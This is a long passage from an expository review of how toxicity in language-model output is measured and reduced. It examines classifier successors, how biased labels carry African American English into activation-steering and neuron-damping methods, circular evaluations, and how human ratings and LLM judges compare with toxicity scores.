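| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |

The results of the 140 papers in the last three groups depend directly on the score. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers have to fetch from the original datasets. They can then compare a new classifier with Perspective API on the same texts. But the archive can't score text that a language model writes next year, so researchers will have no Perspective API result for a new intervention to compare with Lee and colleagues' 0.245.

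Hartmann and colleagues compared the likely successors with a list of requirements but ran no tests of their own. Two of these tools, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained to check text against a written policy.

| Successor | Faults it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's labels and idea of toxicity; high scores for swearing in any tone; bias against minorities; only seven languages, against Perspective API's 18 | Anyone can download it and keep using the same copy |
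| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | The company can replace the model behind the same name, so scores may drift | 13 fixed categories instead of Jigsaw's attributes |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Results depend on a prompt that researchers seldom version carefully | Users write the definition; downloadable weights |

Detoxify avoids the problem of drift, so its scores are more repeatable than Perspective API's, but they measure much the same idea of toxicity because Detoxify was trained on comments from Jigsaw's public competitions. OpenAI's endpoint uses new categories, but its scores still depend on one company's unannounced updates. The endpoint is also free, and researchers came to rely on Perspective API because it was free.

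Models that follow a written policy make the biggest difference. A researcher could tell Llama Guard to ignore friendly swearing and flag polite contempt, which no setting of Perspective API allowed, though its reliability at this would need testing. The policy also becomes part of the measurement, so two laboratories with different prompts could report toxicity rates for the same model that are barely comparable. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the prompt and settings of any language model they use as a judge. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible and calibrated open classifiers otherwise.

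## How bias in the labels enters the intervention

An internal intervention can build a bias against African American English (AAE) into a language model, whereas a biased classifier only makes the model's scores misleading. Researchers use labelled texts to locate toxicity in the model, and if AAE is more common among the texts labelled toxic, whatever they subtract or damp will include some of the dialect. If the classifier that scores the result shares the bias, it will score the loss of AAE as a reduction in toxicity.

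### A toxicity direction that contains dialect

Suppose that a text's activations are the sum of a few fixed vectors:

*x* = *b* + *t* (if the text is labelled toxic) + *d* (if the text is in AAE).

Here *b* is a baseline, *t* is the shift that goes with toxicity and *d* is the shift that goes with the dialect. If AAE makes up a share *p*₁ of the texts labelled toxic and *p*₀ of the others, the two groups have average activations of *b* + *t* + *p*₁*d* and *b* + *p*₀*d*. The difference of means, which many methods use as the toxicity direction, is

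*t* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*d*.

With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₀ = 0.10, this is *t* + 0.2*d*. Subtracting it moves every text 0.2*d* away from AAE, including texts that are neither toxic nor in AAE.

The effect of subtracting even a fifth of *d* builds up over a sentence, because subtracting a vector at the last layer changes the odds between two words exponentially. If adding *d* raises the score of "ain't" by 3 units relative to "isn't", subtracting 0.2*d* multiplies the odds of "ain't" by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. After four such choices, the odds of the AAE version of a sentence relative to the standard version fall to 9% of what they were. A stronger intervention increases the push against the dialect as well as against toxicity.

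Biased labels can create the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ even if AAE speakers are no more hostile than anyone else. In a hypothetical dataset, 15% of texts are in AAE, and a fifth of the texts in each variety are really toxic and correctly labelled. The labels are wrong for 26% of the harmless AAE texts and 4.5% of the other harmless texts, the error rates of one classifier that Sap, Card and colleagues trained on tweets. AAE then makes up 23% of the texts labelled toxic and 12% of the rest, and only 76% of the texts labelled toxic really are. If *t* stands for real toxicity, the difference of means is therefore 0.76*t* + 0.11*d*. Researchers who increase the strength enough to subtract a full *t* also subtract 0.15*d*.

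A gap can also arise when every label is correct, because many toxic comments attack minorities and name them. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and an estimated 0.2% of the others. Because the word is rare in both groups, the difference of means would contain only about 3% of the shift associated with it. A classifier can give the word much more weight, since most of the comments containing it were toxic. A direction from a trained probe may therefore carry more bias against identity terms than a difference of means.

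Small samples can produce a gap by chance. The gated method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues needs only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. If a tenth of the sentences in both sources were in AAE, *p*₁ − *p*₀ would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 32), or about 0.075, so a gap of seven or eight percentage points in either direction would not be unusual.

This derivation assumes that toxicity and dialect each shift the activations by a fixed amount and that the shifts add up. Real models are more complicated, and they may represent hostility in AAE differently from hostility in standard English. The derivation also treats *t* and *d* as separate directions. If they overlap, even subtracting *t* alone would push the model away from the dialect. They might overlap, for example, because the model represents a swearword in much the same way whether it is an insult or a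 normal part of AAE.

The last assumption is that the two groups of texts differ in no other way. Any other feature that is more common in one group adds its own term. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as likely examples, and notes that some imbalance can remain even after researchers balance their data.

The same problem occurs with concepts unrelated to toxicity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a direction meant to change the age of people in generated pictures. When the example prompts contrasted a young woman with an old man, the direction also changed gender.

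In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another or followed from it. On the contradictory examples, they nearly always answered "contradiction" when they succeeded and "entailment" when they failed. A vector meant to separate good reasoning from bad therefore captured almost only the unwanted feature, a preference for one answer over the other, much as if *p*₁ − *p*₀ were close to 1.

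### Damping a neuron that responds to dialect

AurA, the method of Suau and colleagues, damps neurons instead of subtracting a direction, but the same gap affects it. Take a neuron that responds to AAE and to nothing else, again with shares of 0.30 and 0.10. If we draw one sentence from each group at random, the toxic-labelled one gets the higher response with probability 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The two responses are equal with probability 0.66, and AUROC counts a tie as half, so the neuron's AUROC is 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60. In general,

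AUROC = 0.5 + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/2,

and AurA's damping factor becomes 1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₀) = 0.8. The neuron loses a fifth of its response although it has nothing to do with toxicity.

Unlike subtraction, which shifts every text, damping this neuron affects only text that activates it. The model would handle standard English exactly as before, so perplexity on Wikipedia, the usual check for side effects, would show no damage.

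Suau and colleagues expect AurA to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent, but a set of toxic sentences with too much AAE in it also represents AAE. The significance test in GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, would narrowly exclude the neuron in this example from the intervention, since the cut-off with 700 sentences of each kind is 0.61. But the test is designed to exclude neurons that stand out by chance. With more data, the cut-off moves closer to 0.5, and a neuron that reflects a real imbalance in the labels will pass.

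### A classifier that shares the bias

An evaluation is circular if the labels used to locate toxicity come from the same source as the labels used to train the scoring classifier. Both sets may then contain the same mistakes, and the score will improve when the intervention acts on those mistakes.

Suppose a classifier gives harmless standard English an average score of 0.10 and harmless AAE an average of 0.30. A model that writes only harmless text, 20% of it in AAE and the rest in standard English, scores 0.14 on average. If an intervention only reduces the share of AAE to 5%, the score drops to 0.11. This would look like a 21% reduction in toxicity, although the output was never toxic.

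AurA's evaluation has this weakness because the classifier that scored toxicity learned from labels produced in the same way as those used to find AurA's neurons. Suau and colleagues found the neurons with Jigsaw's 2018 dataset of Wikipedia comments. They wanted a classifier whose training data did not overlap with those comments, and noted that Perspective API's might, because Jigsaw had released the dataset. Yet their own comparison of classifiers says the RoBERTa model they chose was trained on Jigsaw's 2018, 2019 and 2020 datasets. Its model card, *Toxicity Classification Model*, lists the same three datasets, with about 2 million English examples in total. We can't tell whether the classifier's training data included the 2,500 sentences that Suau and colleagues used.

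Suau and colleagues chose this classifier because it agreed best with Perspective API, with a kappa of 0.66. Six classifiers trained on other collections had kappas from 0.01 to 0.47. The shared Jigsaw data probably explain part of this difference, but the classifiers' thresholds matter too. One of the six marked only 6% of the texts as toxic, while Perspective API marked 55.7%. With rates that far apart, kappa can't exceed 0.10, even if the two rank the texts identically. The kappa of 0.66 shows that the replacement behaves like Perspective API, but it isn't independent evidence that either one is right about AAE.

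Suau and colleagues also used HONEST, a test that does not depend on Jigsaw's labels. It gives the model simple sentence openings and counts how many continuations contain words from a lexicon of hurtful terms. In all seven models, AurA reduced this count by less (15% to 38%) than it reduced the classifier's score (24% to 54%). Mistral-7B had the largest drop in classifier score and the smallest in lexicon count. We would expect this gap if the classifier rewarded a shared bias, but the two tests also use different prompts, and the lexicon does not include every insult. Because the lexicon count also fell, at least some of the improvement does not depend on the RoBERTa classifier.

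The experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues have a similar overlap, because Perspective API and Detoxify were both trained on Jigsaw's data. Wang and colleagues did better by using other datasets to locate toxicity, but datasets can share a bias if their annotators misread AAE in the same way.

### What detoxification did to AAE in GPT-2

The best early evidence comes from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways, then tested how well it handled AAE and text that mentions minorities.

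| Method | How it works | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Trains the model further on non-toxic comments | The weights, through ordinary training |
| PPLM | Nudges the activations so that a toxicity classifier reading them gives a lower score | The activations, while the model runs |
| GeDi | Combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model | The word probabilities |
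| Filtering | Generates ten continuations and returns the one a classifier rates least toxic | Nothing in the model |

Most of these methods differ from the internal interventions described so far. PPLM comes closest, because it moves the activations in whatever direction lowers a classifier's score. If that classifier is linear, like a probe, the direction is always the same and PPLM works much like subtraction.

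All four methods relied on the Jigsaw comments that Borkan and colleagues described. To avoid the cases on which people disagreed most, Xu and colleagues left out comments that 10% to 50% of annotators had called toxic, but this does not remove a bias that most annotators share.

They first measured perplexity on tweets that Perspective API considered non-toxic. One set of tweets was in AAE, and another contained white-aligned English versions of the same tweets. A third set of 1,000 tweets contained words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican". The detoxified models became worse at predicting all three sets, but the damage was disproportionately large for AAE and for tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. (Filtering can't affect perplexity, since it only chooses among finished texts.)

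Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. That figure comes from an extreme setting, but the gap also grew with strength for the other methods, as the additive model would predict. Welbl and colleagues later found a similar difference between the dialects.

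Xu and colleagues then tested the models' generated text. They prompted each model with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 white-aligned tweets and had it add 30 tokens to each. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2 and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant and which was closer in style.

The crowdworkers judged the text from all four methods less toxic than the original model's, but its quality was usually worse, and the decline was larger after AAE prompts on every measure. The largest difference was in relevance. Workers chose GeDi's continuation as the more relevant one half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned prompts. In one example, the narrator confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the white-aligned version grammatically, with "so I said that she shouldn't wear",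 but continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

With only 50 prompts per dialect, the exact size of these differences is uncertain. Crowdworkers who did not know AAE may also have misjudged its fluency. The perplexity results, which don't depend on the crowdworkers' judgment, show differences in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels, partly because annotators mistake AAE for toxic language and partly because so many toxic comments target minorities. This is plausible, since four quite different methods all relied on the same labels. However, they did not repeat the experiment with labels that weren't correlated with AAE or mentions of minorities. Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 was already much worse at AAE, and any change to a model might do the most harm where the model is weakest. Training the same methods on balanced data would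 help distinguish these explanations, as would making a random change of similar strength to the model.

The harm to users would be the same under either explanation. Xu and colleagues expect that AAE speakers would have to switch to white-aligned English to get good results. They also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam, as a detoxified system that avoids a whole subject.

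### Steering towards AAE

If labels can accidentally push a model away from AAE, researchers should be able to push it towards AAE deliberately. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports such an experiment with six chat models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. All six assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one, even after an opening in AAE.

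The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in AAE and used another language model, Gemini, to translate them into standard English. For 7,000 pairs, they subtracted the activations for the standard version from those for the AAE version and averaged the differences to estimate the dialect direction, *d*. To decide where to add *d*, they added random noise to the model's input at the words that mark the dialect. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and chose the four layers where this best recovered the preference for AAE. They added *d* at those layers while the model ran.

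In a multiple-choice test, the models had to pick the better continuation of an AAE opening. Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. After standard English openings, the share of standard choices changed by at most 3 points. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% in five models, but by 19% in Phi-3. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

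Three native speakers of AAE then compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which came from the steered model. They chose the steered continuation as the better match for the dialect in 73.0% of judgments and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They also found the steered text more natural and flagged it as exaggerated AAE less often (5.1% against 35.2%). The three speakers belonged to the research team, so outside raters should repeat the test.

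This is good evidence that a model's activations contain a usable dialect direction, as the additive model assumes. It also suggests that researchers can change dialect without a comparable loss of other abilities. The paper warns that reversing the direction could amplify the bias, and subtracting *t* + 0.2*d* would do that to a small degree.

The researchers did not measure toxicity, so we don't know what happens to it. Their pairs may also differ in more than dialect. In one pair, the translation replaced "bull ish" with "nonsense", so the AAE version is also ruder. If this happened often, the dialect direction would include some swearing, just as a toxicity direction can include some dialect.

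No one seems to have published a test of how well a model still handles harmless AAE after a toxicity direction is subtracted or toxicity neurons are damped. Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues measured the loss of AAE after detoxification, but mostly with other methods. The 2026 experiment changed activations but did not try to reduce toxicity. The derivation shows how these interventions could make a model worse at handling AAE, and the experiments make this likely, but the size of the effect in current methods is unknown.

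### Pairs that match in dialect

The unwanted term disappears if *p*₁ = *p*₀. Researchers can achieve this by choosing or weighting their texts so that AAE makes up the same share of both groups. Matched pairs are stricter. If every toxic text has a non-toxic partner in the same dialect, each AAE pair gives

(*b* + *t* + *d*) − (*b* + *d*) = *t*,

and each standard English pair also gives *t*. In AurA, an AAE neuron would then have an AUROC of 0.5 and keep its full response.

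Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, built a detoxification method called ProFS on this idea. They model the activations of a toxic sentence as a sum of four parts, which represent common words, toxicity, context and noise. Its non-toxic partner has the same context but no toxic part, so the context cancels when they subtract one from the other. They then remove the direction associated with common words, find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences, and delete those from the model's weights.

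The cancellation is only approximate. With 500 pairs in GPT-2, the two strongest directions promoted swearwords, but the next two promoted words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", which relate more to topic than to toxicity. Researchers therefore have to decide how many directions to delete.

Uppaal and colleagues also report that ProFS is robust to incorrect labels. Swapping the labels of a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, which hardly affects the directions the method finds. This protects against annotators who click the wrong answer, but not against a consistent bias. If annotators consistently label the AAE sentence toxic and its standard English partner non-toxic, *d* is part of every difference, and ProFS will delete it along with *t*.

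Pairs that match only in meaning can be worse than no pairs. If 30% of the toxic sentences are in AAE and every polite rewrite is in standard English, the difference of means is *t* + 0.3*d*, compared with *t* + 0.2*d* in the original example. Wang and colleagues prompted Vicuna-13B to paraphrase sentences "in a polite and completely non-toxic way", and a language model may well switch to standard English when prompted to be polite. They removed paraphrases that were empty, irrelevant or nonsensical, but this filter would not remove a sentence because its dialect had changed. They acknowledge that Vicuna's biases could carry over into the steering vectors.

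A better pair would be a hostile and a friendly sentence, both in AAE and ideally with the same swearwords. Someone who knows the dialect has to decide which sentence is hostile. An annotator who reads "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult would label it hostile, and matching the dialect and swearwords would not correct the mistake.

Researchers who can't collect such pairs could estimate *d* separately, as in the 2026 experiment, and remove its component from the toxicity direction before using it. This needs no new toxicity labels. But if toxicity and dialect overlap in the model's activations, this step also removes part of *t*, and the intervention leaves more of the real hostility in place.

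## What people say about the output after the intervention

The most direct test of a lower toxicity score is to have people read what the model writes before and after the intervention. Welbl and colleagues did this at DeepMind in 2021. Their annotators found the detoxified text less toxic on average but disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained.

### A model that scored almost zero

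Welbl and colleagues studied a model with 1.4 billion parameters (individual weights), trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They filtered its training data, filtered its output, and applied PPLM, which nudges the model's activations away from toxicity. They also combined the three. The table shows the Probability of Toxicity, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

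| Method | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest filter on the training data | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Filter on the output | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A score of 0.01 leaves almost no room for improvement, so the researchers had people judge the output to check whether such low scores were still meaningful. They prepared 300 continuations for each setting and gave each one to at least three annotators from a pool of 49. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and stopped at the end of a sentence. The usual 20 tokens often give too little context, and cutting a word short can leave a fragment such as "ass", which wrongly raises the score.

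Annotators saw the prompt but rated only what the continuation added to it. The words "in nice houses" are harmless alone, but annotators were told to count them as toxic after "Poor people don't deserve to live". They chose from the same four answers as Jigsaw's annotators. Welbl and colleagues dropped the "not sure" answers, counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average. Since few detoxified continuations score highly, they included extra high-scoring ones and weighted the averages to correct for this.

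They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average difference between two ratings of the same text and *D*ₑ is the average difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole collection. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. It was 0.49 for the unaltered model and 0.48 for all the models together. If a fifth of all ratings were "toxic", two random ratings would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and an alpha of 0.49 would mean that two annotators of the same text differed about 16% of the time.

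Annotators disagreed partly because the instructions did not specify whether toxicity included neutral reports of war, quotations of toxic text, rudeness towards Nazis, or reclaimed slurs used by a model, which belongs to none of the groups that reclaimed them.

On average, annotators rated the text less toxic after every method was applied, and methods with lower scores mostly got lower toxicity ratings from annotators too. So the scores were a reasonable guide to the broad effect of these methods. The text also stayed about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

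The result was different for individual texts with high scores. The higher the unaltered model's continuations scored, the more likely annotators were to call them toxic. After strong detoxification, annotators judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. These included a tasting note about a refreshing beer (0.90), an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95), and an anniversary greeting to gay friends (0.89).

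Identity terms appeared in many of these false alarms. The word "gay" occurred in 4.1% of the unaltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. The share with "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers checked 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, so a good part of the flagged text may still have been toxic.

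The evidence is most limited for the strongest detoxification. The researchers planned to draw about 45 of the 300 continuations in each setting from the top quarter of the toxicity scale, but they could find only three when all three methods were combined.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to internal interventions. The rank correlation between Perspective API's scores and the human ratings was 0.49 for the unaltered model. It fell to 0.30 with the strictest training filter and to 0.17 when the output filter was added, but PPLM, the only method that changes activations, raised it to 0.59. Changing activations therefore doesn't always make the score less reliable. But PPLM by itself lowered toxicity scores the least, and current interventions reach much lower scores than it did.

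### Why false alarms take over

After a successful intervention, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are false alarms, even if the classifier works as well as before. The table shows this for 1,000 continuations as true toxicity falls from 20% to 2%, using a classifier that flags 90% of toxic texts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
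| Toxic continuations | 200 | 20 |
| Toxic and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Harmless but flagged | 40 | 49 |
| All flagged | 220 | 67 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 27% |

The intervention removes toxic text, the source of correct flags, and leaves more harmless text for the classifier to wrongly flag. In this case, toxicity falls by 90% but the flagged share falls by only 70%, so the score understates the improvement.

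The same arithmetic could explain the figures for "gay". If flagged continuations containing the word stayed as common and all other flagged continuations became ten times rarer, the word's share would rise from 4.1% to about 30%. The paper doesn't report the counts needed to check whether this happened.

Filtering the output adds to the problem. Welbl and colleagues filtered with one classifier and scored with another, and the filter removed most of the text that both would have flagged. The two classifiers disagreed on most of the high-scoring text that remained, such as the tasting note. An internal intervention may have a similar effect, because it mainly removes text that resembles the examples used to find the toxicity direction.

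This matters when researchers compare methods whose scores are already low. Two hypothetical teams start from the detoxified model in the table, with 67 flagged continuations in 1,000. The first team cuts the number of toxic continuations from 20 to 10, and the classifier flags about 59. The second team's method removes no toxicity but makes the model mention gay people less often, which lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 4%. The classifier then flags about 57, so the second team would rank higher on a leaderboard.

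Actual false-positive rates can be far below 5%. Fereidouni and colleagues sampled ten continuations per prompt and got the flagged share down to 0.48%, so their classifier can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.5% of the harmless ones. Yet if it wrongly flagged just one in 300 harmless continuations, about 70% of the remaining flags would be mistakes. With 0.48% flagged, a test with 10,000 continuations leaves 48 flagged texts, which a researcher could read in an hour. Reading them would reveal the false alarms, but not the toxic text the classifier missed.

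### Prompts in African American English

Welbl and colleagues also prompted the model with tweets in African American English (AAE) and in white-aligned English. Perspective API gave the AAE tweets themselves higher toxicity scores, averaging 0.36 against 0.26 for the white-aligned tweets. The table compares the model's continuations before and after the strictest filter was applied to the training data.

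| | Probability of Toxicity: AAE | Probability of Toxicity: white-aligned | Human rating: AAE | Human rating: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered training data | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to the scores, AAE prompts led to more toxic text both before and after detoxification. The annotators found little difference between the dialects. We would expect this if Perspective API reacted to the dialect and not to extra hostility, but the experiment was too small to prove it. Each human rating comes from 100 continuations and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the experiment could have missed even a gap of eight or nine percentage points. The measures also differ, since Probability of Toxicity depends on the worst of many continuations and the human rating is an average.

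Human ratings also become less informative as toxicity gets rarer. Annotators who mistakenly call 2% of harmless texts toxic would produce a rating of about 0.02 for a model that never wrote anything toxic. The ratings in the bottom row may therefore come mostly from such mistakes.

Welbl and colleagues did not tell the annotators which texts came from AAE prompts or that some speakers reclaim slurs. They defended this by arguing that a language model has no identity and shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, but they accepted that this would be wrong for some applications. One example would be helping an AAE speaker write a message to a friend.

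Detoxification also made the model worse at predicting AAE, as measured by loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The unaltered model's loss was already higher on AAE tweets (5.53) than on white-aligned ones (4.77), and filtering the training data raised it more on AAE. The researchers suggest that the unaltered model did worse on AAE because only 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in that dialect. Loss also rose more on sentences about female actors than on those about male actors, although the two losses had been almost equal before (3.414 and 3.412). These results agree with Xu, Pathak and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2.

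A small rise in loss is less reassuring than it sounds. Imagine an output filter that rejects every text about women but lets one rejected text in 100 million through. If ε is that tiny share and *n* is the number of tokens in a document, the loss per token can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / *n*.

For a document of 100 tokens, the limit is 18.4 / 100, or about 0.18. The filter would have removed practically all text about women, yet the loss would hardly rise. Welbl and colleagues therefore treat a large rise in loss as a sign of bias, but they don't conclude from a small rise that there is no bias.

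### People compare AurA with the original

Suau and colleagues had people evaluate their neuron-damping method, AurA, because they knew that Perspective API raises many false alarms and that their own classifier largely agrees with it. They gave each of seven models 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts and generated two continuations of each prompt, one with AurA and one without. For each pair, five annotators from a pool of 108 judged whether one continuation contained more rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language and whether one fitted the prompt better.

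The table sets their answers beside the reduction in the classifier's score.

| Model | Classifier's score divided by | AurA less toxic | Original less toxic | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 37% | 12% | 51% |
| Falcon-7B | 2.1 | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| MPT-7B | 1.8 | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7 | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Falcon-40B | 1.6 | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| MPT-30B | 1.6 | 31% | 13% | 56% |
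| GPT2-XL | 1.3 | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| Average | – | 35% | 14% | 51% |

People preferred AurA's output most clearly in the models where the toxicity score had fallen most, and hardly at all in GPT2-XL, where it had fallen least. This is some of the best evidence that readers notice a difference when an internal intervention lowers the score.

Suau and colleagues say annotators found AurA's continuations about half as toxic as the originals. The answers don't establish that figure, because annotators said only which continuation in each pair was more toxic, not whether either was toxic. If both continuations were harmless in every pair rated "equal", the originals were toxic 35% of the time and AurA's 14%, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. If both were toxic in every such pair, the figures would be 86% and 65%, a factor of only 1.3. The true factor is probably somewhere in between. This range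 assumes that each continuation is either toxic or not, but two continuations can also differ in how toxic they are.

The paper marks the toxicity result for all seven models as statistically significant, but its test checks whether the three possible answers were equally common, so a large number of ties is enough to produce a significant result. Leaving out the ties and counting each prompt once shows a clear preference for AurA in six models. For GPT2-XL, the split is 28 to 23, which could easily be chance.

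Annotators also judged AurA's text less coherent in 32% of comparisons and more coherent in 14%. For Llama-2-7B, they judged it less coherent half the time. This loss of coherence is unlikely to be the only reason they called the text less toxic. When they found both continuations equally coherent, they still judged AurA's less toxic in 35% of cases and the original model's less toxic in 6%.

Since the table gives only combined answers, it doesn't show how often the five annotators split. It also doesn't show whether people who mind swearing and people who mind contempt preferred AurA for different reasons. Both groups could give the same answer to the question about "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language".

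### Who rates the newer methods

Human ratings are still uncommon in this research. Of eight papers from 2025 and 2026 on reducing toxicity by changing activations, two include them. These are *CausalDetox*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026). *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* and *CircuitSteer* (2026) use an LLM judge of toxicity in addition to a classifier. The other four, including *LinEAS* (2025), measure toxicity only with classifiers. The eight papers are not a systematic sample, but they include several of the methods with the lowest reported toxicity scores.

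Even when people rate the output, their ratings may not show whether steering works. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, three annotators rated the quality of the text and how well it met its goal, each from 1 to 5. For meeting the goal, the new method scored 4.1 in Qwen3-8B and an earlier steering method scored 3.9. The annotators rated only text from steered models, so their ratings can't show whether people found it less toxic than the original model's text. The paper also gives a single score for two tasks, detoxification and writing answers that users prefer.

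Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and reading toxic text is unpleasant. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, 62% of annotators said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text. In their paper on sparse autoencoders, Goyal and colleagues still recommend human annotation for future work, because automatic detectors may miss harms that depend on nuance or culture.

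### Similar reductions, different text

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) steer a model along related sparse-autoencoder features in several layers at once. They point out that two methods can lower toxicity by similar amounts and still produce very different text, because a lower score may come from a safer, evasive or incoherent answer. They used GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate toxicity and fluency separately, each from 0 to 2, and included some of the texts in the paper.

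One prompt was a threat of violence. An older method, which adds a steering vector at a single layer, turned a threatening continuation into one about "two new recruits" and a design representing aspects of a war. The toxicity rating fell from 2 to 0, but fluency stayed at 0.12, which is close to unreadable. Another prompt was an angry complaint about links to a website. The unaltered model continued the abuse, while the model steered by *CircuitSteer* wrote about public records and homes for families. The toxicity rating again fell from 2 to 0, although the steered model had mostly changed the subject.

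A third prompt insulted a woman called Nyberg. The unaltered model accused her of stealing from customers. After steering, it wrote that she should report herself to HR and "does not understand the concept of professionalism". Fluency rose from 0.72 to 1.85 and toxicity fell from 1.8 to 0.8. Steering replaced crude abuse with contempt in professional language, so a reader who cares mainly about contempt might see little improvement.

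The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their point. They also list the five continuations of RealToxicityPrompts whose toxicity scores, measured by the Detoxify classifier, fell most under their method. This list is more revealing because the examples were selected by the size of the fall. The largest fall, 0.934, came when the model stopped making a crude joke about cameras at the writer's own expense. The next largest, 0.585, came from a complaint about a seat, with some mild swearing. The third, 0.375, came from a remark about how awful a yeast infection had been. None of these three texts attacks another person in the parts that the paper prints.

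The other two were more hostile. One mentioned burning in hell, and its score fell by 0.309. The other was an angry comment about white writers, and its score fell by 0.225. Five texts are too few to show what drove the average, but they confirm that harmless text can contribute some of the largest reductions.

The LLM judge was instructed to count profanity as toxic only if it was meant to attack somebody, so it would have rated the joke differently. Saadatinia and colleagues therefore used two ideas of toxicity in one paper, one for the main results and another for comparing toxicity with fluency. By the judge's ratings, the older method achieved its largest reductions in toxicity only where fluency dropped sharply. The classifier's scores alone could not have distinguished those reductions from ones that preserved fluency.

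### Is an LLM judge a second opinion?

An LLM judge is useful as a second instrument if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. The experiment with PID steering in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* suggests that it does. Its two judges not only found more toxicity than the RoBERTa classifier did but also ranked some methods differently. In Gemma2-2B, the classifier preferred ITI-C, which steers selected attention heads, to a layer-by-layer method called sequential Linear-AcT:

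| Method | RoBERTa classifier | Llama3-8B-Instruct | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 5.36% | 6.10% |
| Sequential Linear-AcT | 1.00% | 4.13% | 4.64% |

The classifier's figures are so close that chance could explain their order, since each varied by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points between runs. But a researcher who had only the classifier would have ranked the methods in the opposite order from both judges. PID steering itself came first on all three measures, which makes its lead more credible.

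Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters would be, because language models learn from much the same web text and may pick up the same associations with dialect or identity terms. One judge, Llama3-8B-Instruct, is also closely related to Llama3-8B, one of the models whose output it rated. Researchers have found that LLM judges can favour their own output, though such a preference might affect steered and unsteered text alike.

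The only way to find out whether an LLM judge rates text as people do is to compare its ratings with theirs. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) cite an analysis of language-processing research in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge made this comparison. For their own comparison, they had a language model write 521 sentences of varying toxicity. Fifteen people rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68. Ten models then rated the same sentences under 12 combinations of prompt and rating scale.

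The judges' average ratings were off by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective API and 1.03 for Detoxify, both of which rated the sentences too low. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, whose scores Vaugrante and Hagendorff stretched from 0–1 to 1–7. Doing so treats a prediction of how many people would object as a measure of how strongly they would object. The judges' agreement with people is still impressive, with an alpha of 0.94 against the average human rating when they were given the most detailed prompts.

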